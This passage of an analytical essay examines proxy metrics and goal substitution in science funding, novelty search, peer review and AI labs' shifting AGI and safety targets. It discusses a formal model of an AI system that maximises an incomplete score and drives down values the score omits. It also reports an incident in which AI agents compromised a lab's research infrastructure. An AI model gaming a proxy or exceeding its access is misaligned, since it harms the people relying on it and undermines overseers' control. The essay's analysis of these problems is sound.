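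An unclear goal might make substitution more likely, because people then have no independent idea of success to check the metric against. This has some support from psychology. Kahneman and Frederick argued that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing, and Choi and colleagues built on that idea. Someone judging whether a laboratory has improved our understanding of ageing might instead judge how much it has published.

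But Choi and colleagues varied how people were paid and whether they had chosen the strategy, not how clear the goal was. Their participants had been told the strategy and still treated the measure as if it were the strategy, so substitution doesn't require an unclear goal. Disagreement about a goal may protect people from substitution. Researchers who argue about what makes an algorithm fair keep criticising one another's measures, which makes it hard to forget that the measures are stand-ins.

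Many scientists also seem to know the difference between the metric and the goal. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, Müller (2026) draws on almost four decades of applying for and judging grants to argue that funders increasingly reward research that looks good in a proposal. Müller says that applicants and panel members readily admit this in private but carry on as before in public. Fire and Guestrin cite a survey by Fong and Wilhite with more than 12,000 responses, in which most researchers disapproved of manipulating metrics but many felt pressure to do it. Researchers who manipulate a metric while disapproving of doing so are gaming it and have not adopted it as their goal. However, a survey may miss substitution, because people who have stopped noticing the difference between the metric and the goal will not report it.

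The claim is plausible but unproven. An experimenter could test it by giving everyone the same measure and pay, but describing the aim precisely to some people and vaguely to others. The experimenter would then remove the pay and see who still pursued the measure.

An unclear objective may do more damage by weakening the restraint on gaming. In Braganza's simulation, people's concern for the real goal limits how far they corrupt a proxy. But Braganza defines the goal as only what individuals privately know about it, and caring about a goal doesn't restrain people who can't tell which actions serve it. Substitution is also harder to recognise when the objective is unclear. A biologist who defines progress in ageing research as longer-lived mice may have lost sight of the original question, or may have sensibly chosen a version of it that can be answered.

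### When AI makes papers cheap

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work.

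Productive scientists may have taken up AI sooner, so the tools need not have caused the whole difference in output. Much of the data also comes from before chatbots could write a paper. But the pattern could lead to selection even if nobody games the metrics. If scientists who use AI become leaders sooner, they will train more of the next generation, and the topics that suit AI will spread whether or not those topics matter most.

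Since then, AI has weakened the paper count in another way. A hard theorem used to be good evidence that its authors understood the problem. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and the conference's public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. When papers become this much easier to write, the count loses its value as evidence of understanding even if no author cheats.

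*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) presents a simple model of how authors divide their time between research and polish when reviewers can't check every paper. If reviewers can thoroughly check 800 papers and receive 1,600, they check half and judge the rest by appearance. Let q be the share they check and γ the amount an extra hour of polishing adds to an unchecked paper's score. An author who cares only about the score will spend an extra hour on real research only if it adds more to the expected score than polishing would, which is (1 − q) × γ. AI lowers q by increasing the number of papers and raises γ by making polishing easier. If (1 − q) × γ is more than even the first hour of real research would add, the author does no real research.

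The model helps explain why some fields are more exposed than others, though no data support it and few scientists care only about scores. You et al. divide the effort a check takes by how decisive it is. A proof may take months to check, but the result settles the matter, whereas an easy check that settles nothing has a high ratio. They therefore want AI to test the claims in papers and oppose training it to predict reviewers' scores. Testing claims should work well for errors in code or proofs, but it will help less where reviewers disagree about what a correct paper is worth.

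For 2027, STOC allows each author at most five submissions, makes the submissions public under the authors' names, and requires a video for every paper in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The limit reduces the reward for submitting many papers, and public names put authors' reputations at risk if they submit work they can't defend. The video is meant to show that an author understands the work, but it is easier to game because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

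Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) reports a similar proposal for hiring. A group of theory faculty urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Live questions are harder to rehearse for than a video. In Smaldino and McElreath's terms, the limit would also stop committees from selecting who trains the next generation by the length of their publication lists. But a candidate could still gain from volume by producing forty papers with AI and submitting the three most striking. The proposal also returns much of the decision to expert judgement, which is noisy and prone to favouritism. Committee members may still disagree about whether a theorem was worth proving, even when questioning shows that the candidate understands the proof.

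## Searching without a fixed objective

Submission limits and live questioning change how a field judges work, but someone still has to decide what counts as progress. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that for ambitious goals, it can be better not to use progress as a guide at all. Their argument applies even when nobody games the measure of progress.

### Stepping stones

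Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, claim that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An ambitious result takes a series of intermediate results, which they call stepping stones.
2. The stepping stones often don't resemble the final result. Humans have flatworm ancestors, but nobody looking for something like a human would have picked out a flatworm.
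3. Measures of progress usually reward closeness to the final result.
4. People who follow such a measure therefore discard some stepping stones and keep things that look closer but lead nowhere.
5. The more ambitious the result, the less anyone knows about its stepping stones in advance, so the measure misleads more.

Computer scientists call a problem "deceptive" when pursuing a higher score leads to a dead end. A finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, is a simple example. You have to push your fingers further in to get them out.

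The argument depends most on how often stepping stones fail to resemble the result, and nobody has counted this. A measure also doesn't have to reward resemblance to the result. In a finger trap, a score for how loose the tube is would reward the right move, but only someone who understood the trap would think to use it. Researchers starting an ambitious project rarely understand their problem that well.

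### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network, a program made of weighted connections, steers each robot. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of 250 networks, copies the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. In the conventional version, a robot's score depends on how close it is to the exit when its time runs out. Novelty search replaces that score and leaves the rest alone:

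1. Run the robot and record its behaviour, which here means only where it stops.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time.
3. Score the robot by its average distance from them: novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.
5. Copy the high scorers with random changes, and repeat until a robot happens to reach the exit.

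If k is 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest predecessors scores 3, while one that stops 20, 25 and 30 units away scores 25, even if it is much further from the exit.

Lehman and Stanley compared both scores with random selection, and later repeated the hard maze with two walls removed.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
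| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

In the hard maze, some dead ends lie close to the exit. If robots are scored on closeness to the exit, one that stops in such a dead end scores well. Its descendants then have to move away from the exit, and score worse, before they can get any further. Novelty search stops rewarding robots for ending there once a few have done so. The walls also limit how many places a robot can reach, so eventually robots can only do something new by getting better at following corridors.

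Selecting for closeness to the goal was still useful in the medium maze. It easily beat random selection, although it needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty. In the hard maze, measuring the remaining distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line would have removed the deception. The experiment therefore shows that a plausible proxy can be worse than no proxy, not that all proxies are. But measuring distance along the corridors requires a map, which researchers exploring a new field don't have.

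Lehman and Stanley found the same result outside mazes when they evolved controllers for a two-legged robot. With controllers evolved for novelty, the robot walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres with controllers evolved for distance. A distance score can reward a robot for falling as far forward as possible, which doesn't lead towards walking.

### When novelty fails

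With two of the maze's walls removed, robots could wander into the empty space outside and always stop somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then did little better than rewarding robots for getting close to the goal. A laboratory could likewise produce a new result every year without learning much, by testing the same drug on one species after another.

Novelty search can still work when the space of behaviours is large. When Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 points along each robot's route instead of one, it still solved the hard maze consistently. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the exit, it succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places then looked identical. The size of the space matters less than whether the differences being counted are relevant to the task. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance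 of Novelty Search*, point out that the designer needs to know which features of behaviour affect success, though not how they affect it. Novelty search ignores the objective while it runs, but Lehman and Stanley used the objective to choose what to record. They recorded where the robots stopped, rather than how many left turns they made, because they knew that the task was to reach a place.

Novelty search also struggles with harder mazes. On 360 randomly generated mazes, it solved more than the other methods, but every method did worse as the shortest route grew longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the longest mazes. According to *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017), novelty search in a large space can use most of its resources on regions that will never lead to promising solutions. Several later algorithms therefore combine novelty with a conventional score.

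Another option is to keep the objective but divide it up. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, split a maze into regions and scored a robot's progress in each one separately. To choose each parent, their algorithm puts the regions in random order, keeps the robots that did best in the first, then the best of those in the second, and so on. A robot with a poor total score can still become a parent if it did unusually well in one region. On a deceptive maze and a chess puzzle, this method did better than a standard algorithm designed to preserve variety. The standard algorithm generally explored better when the aim was to find as many different behaviours as possible. Some of the problems Lehman and Stanley blame on objectives may therefore come from adding everything into a single score.

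Novelty may also matter less when the changes are proposed by something that already has relevant knowledge, such as a language model. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compares language models that generate new solutions for an evolutionary search. Models whose solutions were more novel did not get better results, while models that more often improved on the best solution so far did. The second finding is nearly true by definition, and the study compared models rather than ways of selecting solutions. Still, the first finding counts against treating novelty as valuable in itself.

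### Pictures nobody was looking for

Lehman and Stanley's other main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. A user picks the pictures they like from a set, and the software produces variations on them. Other users can continue from any published picture. Users have bred recognisable butterflies, cars and a skull, often from ancestors that looked nothing like them. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

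Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six of these pictures again with the same algorithm. This time, software selected the pictures that most resembled the target, for up to 30,000 generations per attempt.

| Picture | Generations users took | Attempts that succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
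| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

At 15 pictures a generation, the skull's line of descent involved about 1,100 pictures. Each failed attempt to recreate it examined 4.5 million.

This result is weaker evidence against objectives than it seems. The experiment replaced users who could recognise faces and symmetry with a program that compared pixels, so it changed the judge as well as the goal. The comparison also starts from a success, because the 1,100 pictures leave out everything that other users bred without ever getting a skull. Finding some recognisable picture is much easier than finding a particular one, just as a lottery is more likely to produce a winner than a winner named in advance. Woolley and Stanley partly accept this, and suggest judging the system by its steady supply of interesting pictures. They also report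 that users who arrive with a particular picture in mind often fail to breed it, which suggests that human judgment alone does not explain the difference.

A foundation that wants interesting biology of any kind could learn from Picbreeder, but if its goal is to understand ageing, the same approach might lead to interesting biology about something else.

### From mazes to science

The maze differs from science in ways that mostly weaken the analogy. Its objective was clear, and the software checked whether each robot had reached the exit. Researchers with an unclear objective might achieve it without recognizing that they had.

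Trials were also quick to run. Novelty search needed an average of about 35,000 trials to solve the hard maze. If the ageing foundation funded 100 laboratories at a time on three-year grants, 35,000 grants would take more than a thousand years. Scientists need fewer trials because they choose experiments far more intelligently than if they varied them at random. But a funder with a small budget still cannot afford to explore everywhere, so it needs some idea of where to look.

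Moreover, if the foundation scored proposals for novelty, laboratories, unlike robots, would learn to describe old work in new words. Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty is not an objective in the usual sense, because it favours no particular part of the search space. That is fair, but novelty is still a metric, and people could game it like any other.

Supporters also cite historical examples. Lotfi and colleagues, who argue that benchmarks deprive ideas of this kind of support, point to Riemann's geometry of 1854, which had no physical use until Einstein needed it for general relativity about sixty years later. They also mention a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors that contained the mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. These cases show that work that looks irrelevant can turn out to be a useful stepping stone, but not how often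 it does, because nobody collects the theses that stayed irrelevant.

Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the innovations a field has lost. They compare this to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison supports keeping some variety, but doesn't help decide how much to spend on it. Uzzi and colleagues, whom they cite, found that the highest-impact papers tend to pair very conventional combinations of earlier work with a few unusual ones. That favours adding some novelty to ordinary science over replacing it, although the study measured impact by citations.

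### Discovering goals by acting

James March, who studied organisations, made an argument that suits unclear objectives better than the maze does. In *The Technology of Foolishness* (1971), he objected to the assumption that sensible people first decide what they want and then choose actions to get it. He argued that people also find out what they want by doing things, so they need some way to act before they have good reasons. He recommended suspending the usual rules for a while to explore alternatives, which he called playfulness, and suggested treating goals as hypotheses.

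The study of heat is a good example. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, which helped to distinguish heat from temperature. Nobody could have set that distinction as a target beforehand, because they would have needed it to state the target.

But March's advice is hard to test and easy to abuse. A laboratory that drifts from studying ageing to studying whatever is easiest to publish can say it has discovered a better goal. Treating a goal as a hypothesis should at least mean that some result could count against it, and March also wanted play to be temporary.

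### Keeping rival ideas alive

A community can also lose a good idea by agreeing too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in 2007 using simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, and learns from their own results and those of their contacts.

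If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky trials can persuade the whole group to drop the new method even when it is better. Nobody then produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, discouraging results spread slowly, and some scientists keep testing the new method long enough to find that it works. Less connected groups therefore settled on the right answer more often, but took longer.

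Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that the advantage of limited sharing appears mainly when the problem is hard, with small groups, little data and two methods of nearly equal quality. Otherwise, sharing everything reduces accuracy only slightly and saves time. Everyone in the model can also tell whether a trial has succeeded. Where scientists disagree about what success is, separate groups may settle on different answers.

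### Funding without a destination

A funder can act on these arguments and still use its judgment by funding people instead of projects. A scientist who notices something unexpected can then pursue it without a new application. The Howard Hughes study is encouraging evidence for this approach, though its result may have other causes. But funding people moves the measurement problem to choosing whom to fund, where publications are still the easiest thing to count.

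In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, fund the outstanding ones and draw lots among the rest. The earlier formula for noisy scores shows why this does little harm to the selection. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true value, and two proposals' scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the higher-scoring proposal is better only about 52% of the time. Lotfi and colleagues add that hurried reviewers tend to rely on the same easily checked signals, so their errors don't cancel out. In that case, drawing lots among proposals with similar scores can improve the selection.

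Several funders have tried allocating grants by lottery. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when it cannot separate proposals near its funding line, and New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer grants. Liu and colleagues surveyed the New Zealand applicants in 2020, and 63% accepted the lottery for those grants, while 40% supported it for other types. Most said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications, which is evidence against the idea that lotteries save effort.

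None of this shows that lotteries produce better research, but they make it easier to find out, since only chance separates the winners from the losers. A foundation that included some low-scoring proposals in the draw could also learn whether its reviewers' scores predict anything. It would still need some way to measure how the research turned out.

Funders can also consider how much reviewers disagree. Scores of 6, 6 and 6 have the same average as scores of 10, 6 and 2, but the second proposal may be the better choice for a funder that cares mostly about rare successes. Lotfi and colleagues regard such disagreement as a sign that a proposal challenges the usual way of framing a problem. They suggest scoring work under several systems, such as one that rewards novelty and one that rewards performance, and accepting the best from each. But reviewers also disagree by chance, as the two NIPS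 committees did. A low score may also come from the only reviewer who noticed a fatal flaw, so a funder has to read the reviewers' reasons as well as their scores.

Novelty also doesn't measure whether a discovery is beneficial, so a new way to make a virus more contagious would score well. Lehman and Stanley later developed a version of novelty search that gives no credit to anything below a minimum standard, and a funder could similarly require safety and sound methods before rewarding variety. Setting the standard requires some agreement about what would be harmful, but people can often agree on that more easily than on what the research is for.

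## Setting targets and changing them

Funders and companies usually set targets even when they cannot say exactly what their goal is, and their first targets are often poor. When the ageing foundation asked each laboratory for six papers in three years, it had little idea which papers would help anyone understand ageing. Ten years later it knows more, and it would be wasteful to ignore what it has learned. But changing the target also has drawbacks. Laboratories may hold back if they expect success to bring a harder target, and people who can rewrite their own target can make it fit whatever they achieved.

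### The ratchet effect

In planned economies, a factory that beat its target then got a higher one. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the resulting trade-off for the factory between a bigger reward now and a harder target later.

Suppose the foundation pays a laboratory 1 for each paper above its target, deducts 1 for each paper below it, and uses this year's output as next year's target. An extra paper earns 1 this year but raises next year's target by one paper, which costs the laboratory 1 next year. If the laboratory values 1 next year at 0.9 today, it gains only 0.1 from the extra paper.

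Raising the target more gently helps less than it might seem to. Suppose the target moves a share λ of the way towards the latest output each year, and δ is how much the laboratory values next year relative to this one. In a programme with no end date, an extra paper is then worth:

(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δλ)

If δ is 0.9, this is 0.1 when the target moves all the way, 0.18 when it moves halfway and 0.53 when it moves a tenth of the way. Moving halfway still removes most of the reward, because part of each increase carries over into later years.

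Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment on firms and workers, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. A laboratory that can take its record to another funder may likewise worry less about a harsher target, but a laboratory in a specialised field with only one funder doesn't have that option.

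The foundation could also avoid the ratchet by revising its target only on evidence that the laboratories do not produce, such as an outside study of which papers replicate. But if the goal is unclear, the laboratories are often the first to notice where a measure fails. A laboratory that discovers an easy way to produce worthless papers has little reason to report it if the report will cost it money. Letting existing grants run under the old rules would reduce that cost, though the foundation would then have to knowingly keep rewarding such papers for up to three years.

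### A score that leaves things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical argument for revising a proxy. In their model, a person wants more of each of L features of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a robot a score that covers only J of the features, where J < L, and the robot keeps raising the score in any way physically possible.

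Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. The score covers only revenue and engagement. If the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, it could develop as follows.

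| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as one likes if two conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set.) Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. To see why, choose any value u and find the highest-scoring feasible state worth at least u to the person. If an omitted feature can still fall, the robot can lower it and use the freed resources to raise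 the score. The highest possible score therefore belongs to a state worth less than u. This holds whichever J features the score covers and whatever method the robot uses.

The second condition matters in practice. In the example, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. If the system began with 3 of everything, the true value would rise from 12 to 14.1 despite the incomplete score. Similarly, a funder whose paper count leads laboratories to stop sharing data loses at most the benefit of shared data, but could lose much more if the count leads them to skip safety precautions.

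The original score was also a good choice at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the value of adding a little more of it, divided by the resources that addition uses. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the current amount. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two features, so revenue and engagement are the right things to reward. Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designers should stop because no further trade between features would help.

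This leads to their second result, that small increases in the score also raise the true value if the person scores the J most sensitive features. The person can then check the new situation and choose the features again. As long as the robot moves slowly between revisions, the true value keeps improving until the J + 1 most sensitive features are tied in sensitivity. The proof assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted feature only to raise the score. Without that assumption, the person can rule out a loss only by switching the robot off immediately.

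Whoever updates the score needs to know a good deal:

- which features matter, including those outside the score
- how much of each there currently is
- which of them would add the most value for the resources they use
- how far the robot can move before the next revision

They also need to keep the power to change the score or stop the robot.

An unclear goal makes each of these harder. People who disagree about the goal will rank the features differently, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave conflicting and uncertain preferences to future work. If nobody has yet formed the right concept, an important feature may be missing from the list. And developers cannot safely observe how an AI would use the power to do serious harm, so they would have to revise their score without seeing the feature they care about most. The method works best for a goal that people understand but cannot express as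 a score.

Whoever updates the targets needs only a rough ranking of what matters most now, which is much less than a definition of the goal. For example, after ten years of being rewarded for papers, biologists with rival theories of ageing could agree that one more careful replication would be more valuable than one more paper.

### How thermometers changed the idea of temperature

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the true goal stays the same and only the score changes. Researchers with an unclear goal also change their idea of what they are looking for, and a measure can help them do this, as the history of the thermometer shows.

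People studying heat first judged it by touch. They trusted the first thermoscopes, which showed hotter and colder without numbers, because the readings mostly agreed with touch. They then used thermoscopes to correct touch. For example, the same lukewarm water can feel hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water.

A numerical temperature scale needed fixed points, but the boiling point of water turned out to be unreliable. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, summarises a history by the philosopher Hasok Chang. In 1776, when the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers, readings of water's boiling point differed by several degrees Fahrenheit even among the best instruments. The natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it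 boiled explosively. Investigators found that steam at standard atmospheric pressure was a steadier reference, using thermometers they already knew were imperfect.

Even thermometers that agreed at both fixed points could disagree in between. To find out which fluid expanded evenly with temperature, investigators needed a reliable thermometer, which was what they were trying to build. In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault instead checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied their construction. Changing the glass in a mercury thermometer could shift the reading by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while changing the density of the air in an air thermometer shifted the reading by only about 0.3°C. This gave Regnault a reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove that they were right.

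Theory then changed the concept of temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute temperature scale from the theory of heat engines and revised it in light of James Joule's work on energy. Joule and Thomson's experiments connected the scale to real gas thermometers.

Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Investigators start from a standard they don't fully trust and use it to produce a better one. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, distinguishes enrichment, which refines an earlier system without contradicting it, from self-correction, which changes its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains why the circularity need not be vicious. Investigators couldn't settle what temperature was before settling how to measure it, or the other way round, but they could improve both answers together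 and check after each round whether theory and instruments fitted each other better.

Instruments can agree because they share an error, as can reviewers who trained in the same laboratory. Isaac argues in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that successful measurement still gives limited but true knowledge of stable "fixed points". This is plausible for temperature, where very different methods converged. For example, an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers all put the freezing point of mercury at around −40°C.

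The method is less promising for goals that people dispute. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that the meaning of quality of life, unlike that of temperature, cannot be standardised. Two patients who want different things from life may give different answers without either making a measurement error. Regnault could also repeat his experiments safely, and he did not face the problem that researchers being measured may change their behaviour to win grants.

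### Telling learning from moving the goalposts

The thermometer and the two economic models suggest four questions to ask when someone changes a target.

1. Who changed it? Regnault had little to gain from a verdict for air over mercury. A company that judges its own success has a lot to gain.
2. Did they say beforehand what would lead them to change it? Regnault's test could have gone against either kind of thermometer.
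3. Does the change make success easier to declare? If so, it needs better evidence behind it.
4. Do earlier results still make sense? A better thermometer preserves most of the old comparisons and explains the exceptions.

None of these four questions is decisive alone. An easier target may be right if the old one was needlessly strict. A harder one may be an excuse to withhold a reward, although benchmark organisers have a good reason to replace a test once the best systems score close to the maximum. Even a change that does well on all four may miss the goal. But if a change does badly on most of them, outsiders should treat any success declared under the new target as weak evidence.

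### Artificial general intelligence

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was founded to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits humanity. For years, its agreement with Microsoft, its main corporate backer, included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects much of the wording.

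| Date | What counted as AGI, or what depended on it |
|---|---|
| 2018 | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total (reported in 2024) |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI, and an independent expert panel verifies the declaration |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technological progress |
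| September 2026 | OpenAI's president says he thinks AGI has arrived, and leaves others to decide |

The 2018 definition, from OpenAI's charter, is demanding, and someone could test it at least roughly by going through occupations. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

The $100 billion figure was easier to check but had little to do with generality. A company could earn that much from one narrow product, or build a very general system and lose money on it. The expert panel, which Microsoft (2025) announced as part of a new agreement, was a better choice of judge. Before that, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a strong reason to dispute the declaration.

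Six months later, the companies removed the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments. OpenAI (2026) gave simplicity, flexibility and greater predictability as the reasons. These are sensible commercial reasons, but they do not reflect any discovery about intelligence. The change also helped the concept of AGI, because those payments no longer depended on what the term meant.

OpenAI's leaders had also changed how they talked about AGI. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying the term was not useful (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), Brockman left it to readers to decide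 whether Astra qualified as AGI but added, "I think we're there."

This last version does badly on all four questions. OpenAI's own president announced the success without a test fixed in advance, and the company cannot fail a standard that everyone can set for themselves. Such a standard also makes earlier claims hard to compare. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI had met some older definitions several years earlier and still falls short of others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, for example, argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. These problems don't cast doubt on what Astra can do, which people can describe task by task without using the term “AGI”.

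People have also moved the boundary in the other direction. Musser describes how the field used to redefine it after each success, as when programs beat people at chess and Go. Some of these changes reflected what people had learned, since a program that could only play chess showed that chess was a poor test of general ability. The old results still made sense afterwards. But a critic who raises the bar after every success without ever saying what would be enough makes their position impossible to test.

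### The automated research intern

Bellan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (2025) reported Altman saying in October 2025 that OpenAI was on track to have an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. OpenAI said on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met the first goal. By "research intern" the company meant an AI that "can carry out" clearly specified research work while people direct it, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

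To its credit, OpenAI kept to its original date. The definition is also a fair reading of "intern", since human interns work under direction too. But in 2025 the phrase "intern-level" did not specify how long the tasks had to be, how often the system had to succeed, or how much help it could have. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI controlled every step, from choosing and defining the goal to measuring and grading the result.

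The evidence shows a large change in how OpenAI's researchers work. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the second figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Researchers also ran more experiments each, though OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown.

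Success rates are more directly relevant to the goal. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge sessions whose outcome it could establish, and found that success had generally risen between January and July. But someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition. Because the definition uses the word "can", a system that succeeds only occasionally could also meet it.

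OpenAI has good evidence that its agents do useful intern-like work, but weaker evidence that they passed a test they could have failed. The company stresses that its measurements are preliminary and that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A definition published alongside the result, like any criteria chosen after the work is done, can be written to justify a verdict already reached. OpenAI could avoid this problem with its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, by publishing the tasks, the required success rate and the permitted amount of human help well in advance, and having someone else grade the results.

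### Raising a safety standard

AI developers also set thresholds for danger, which they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. OpenAI tightened its standards in the summer of 2026 and published its reasons. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, which it later restored with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, citing an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, not just at the end.

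OpenAI changed this standard itself, just as it had defined its own intern goal, but this change made it harder to declare success. It also justified the change by citing events that had gone against the company. This looks much more like learning than the changes to the AGI target did.

The trigger for restricting Astra was also set in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, included a "critical" level for cyber capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have reached that level. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. The restriction therefore constrained Astra much more than it constrained OpenAI's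 training as a whole.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced cyber capabilities blocked. The underlying model still had the capabilities that prompted the August restrictions, so whether the release was consistent with them depends on how well the block works.

The company was less specific about future changes. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our principles* promised transparency about when, how and why its operating principles change. That commits the company to explaining a change, but doesn't limit its reasons for making one. In September OpenAI said it would respond "appropriately" to an unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping development. Outsiders can't easily check that promise, or tell how much stronger "stronger evidence" has to be. OpenAI could make the new standard easier to judge by applying it to its earlier models and publishing which would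 have failed.

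## Benchmarks as the reward system of AI research

AI researchers still have no agreed definition of intelligence, and OpenAI and Microsoft never found a lasting definition of AGI. But researchers have made fast progress, largely by agreeing on tests. These tests also became a reward system for the field, because scores came to influence which papers conferences accept, which projects get funded and how companies present new products.

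### Agreeing on a test instead of a goal

For the field's first three decades, researchers with rival theories of intelligence had no shared way to settle their disputes. Lotfi and colleagues connect this with the cycles of hype and disappointment that ended in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s. From about 1987, funders pushed researchers towards measurable progress on narrow tasks. The most prominent was DARPA, the US military's research agency. The arrangement that emerged, known as the Common Task Framework, has three parts:

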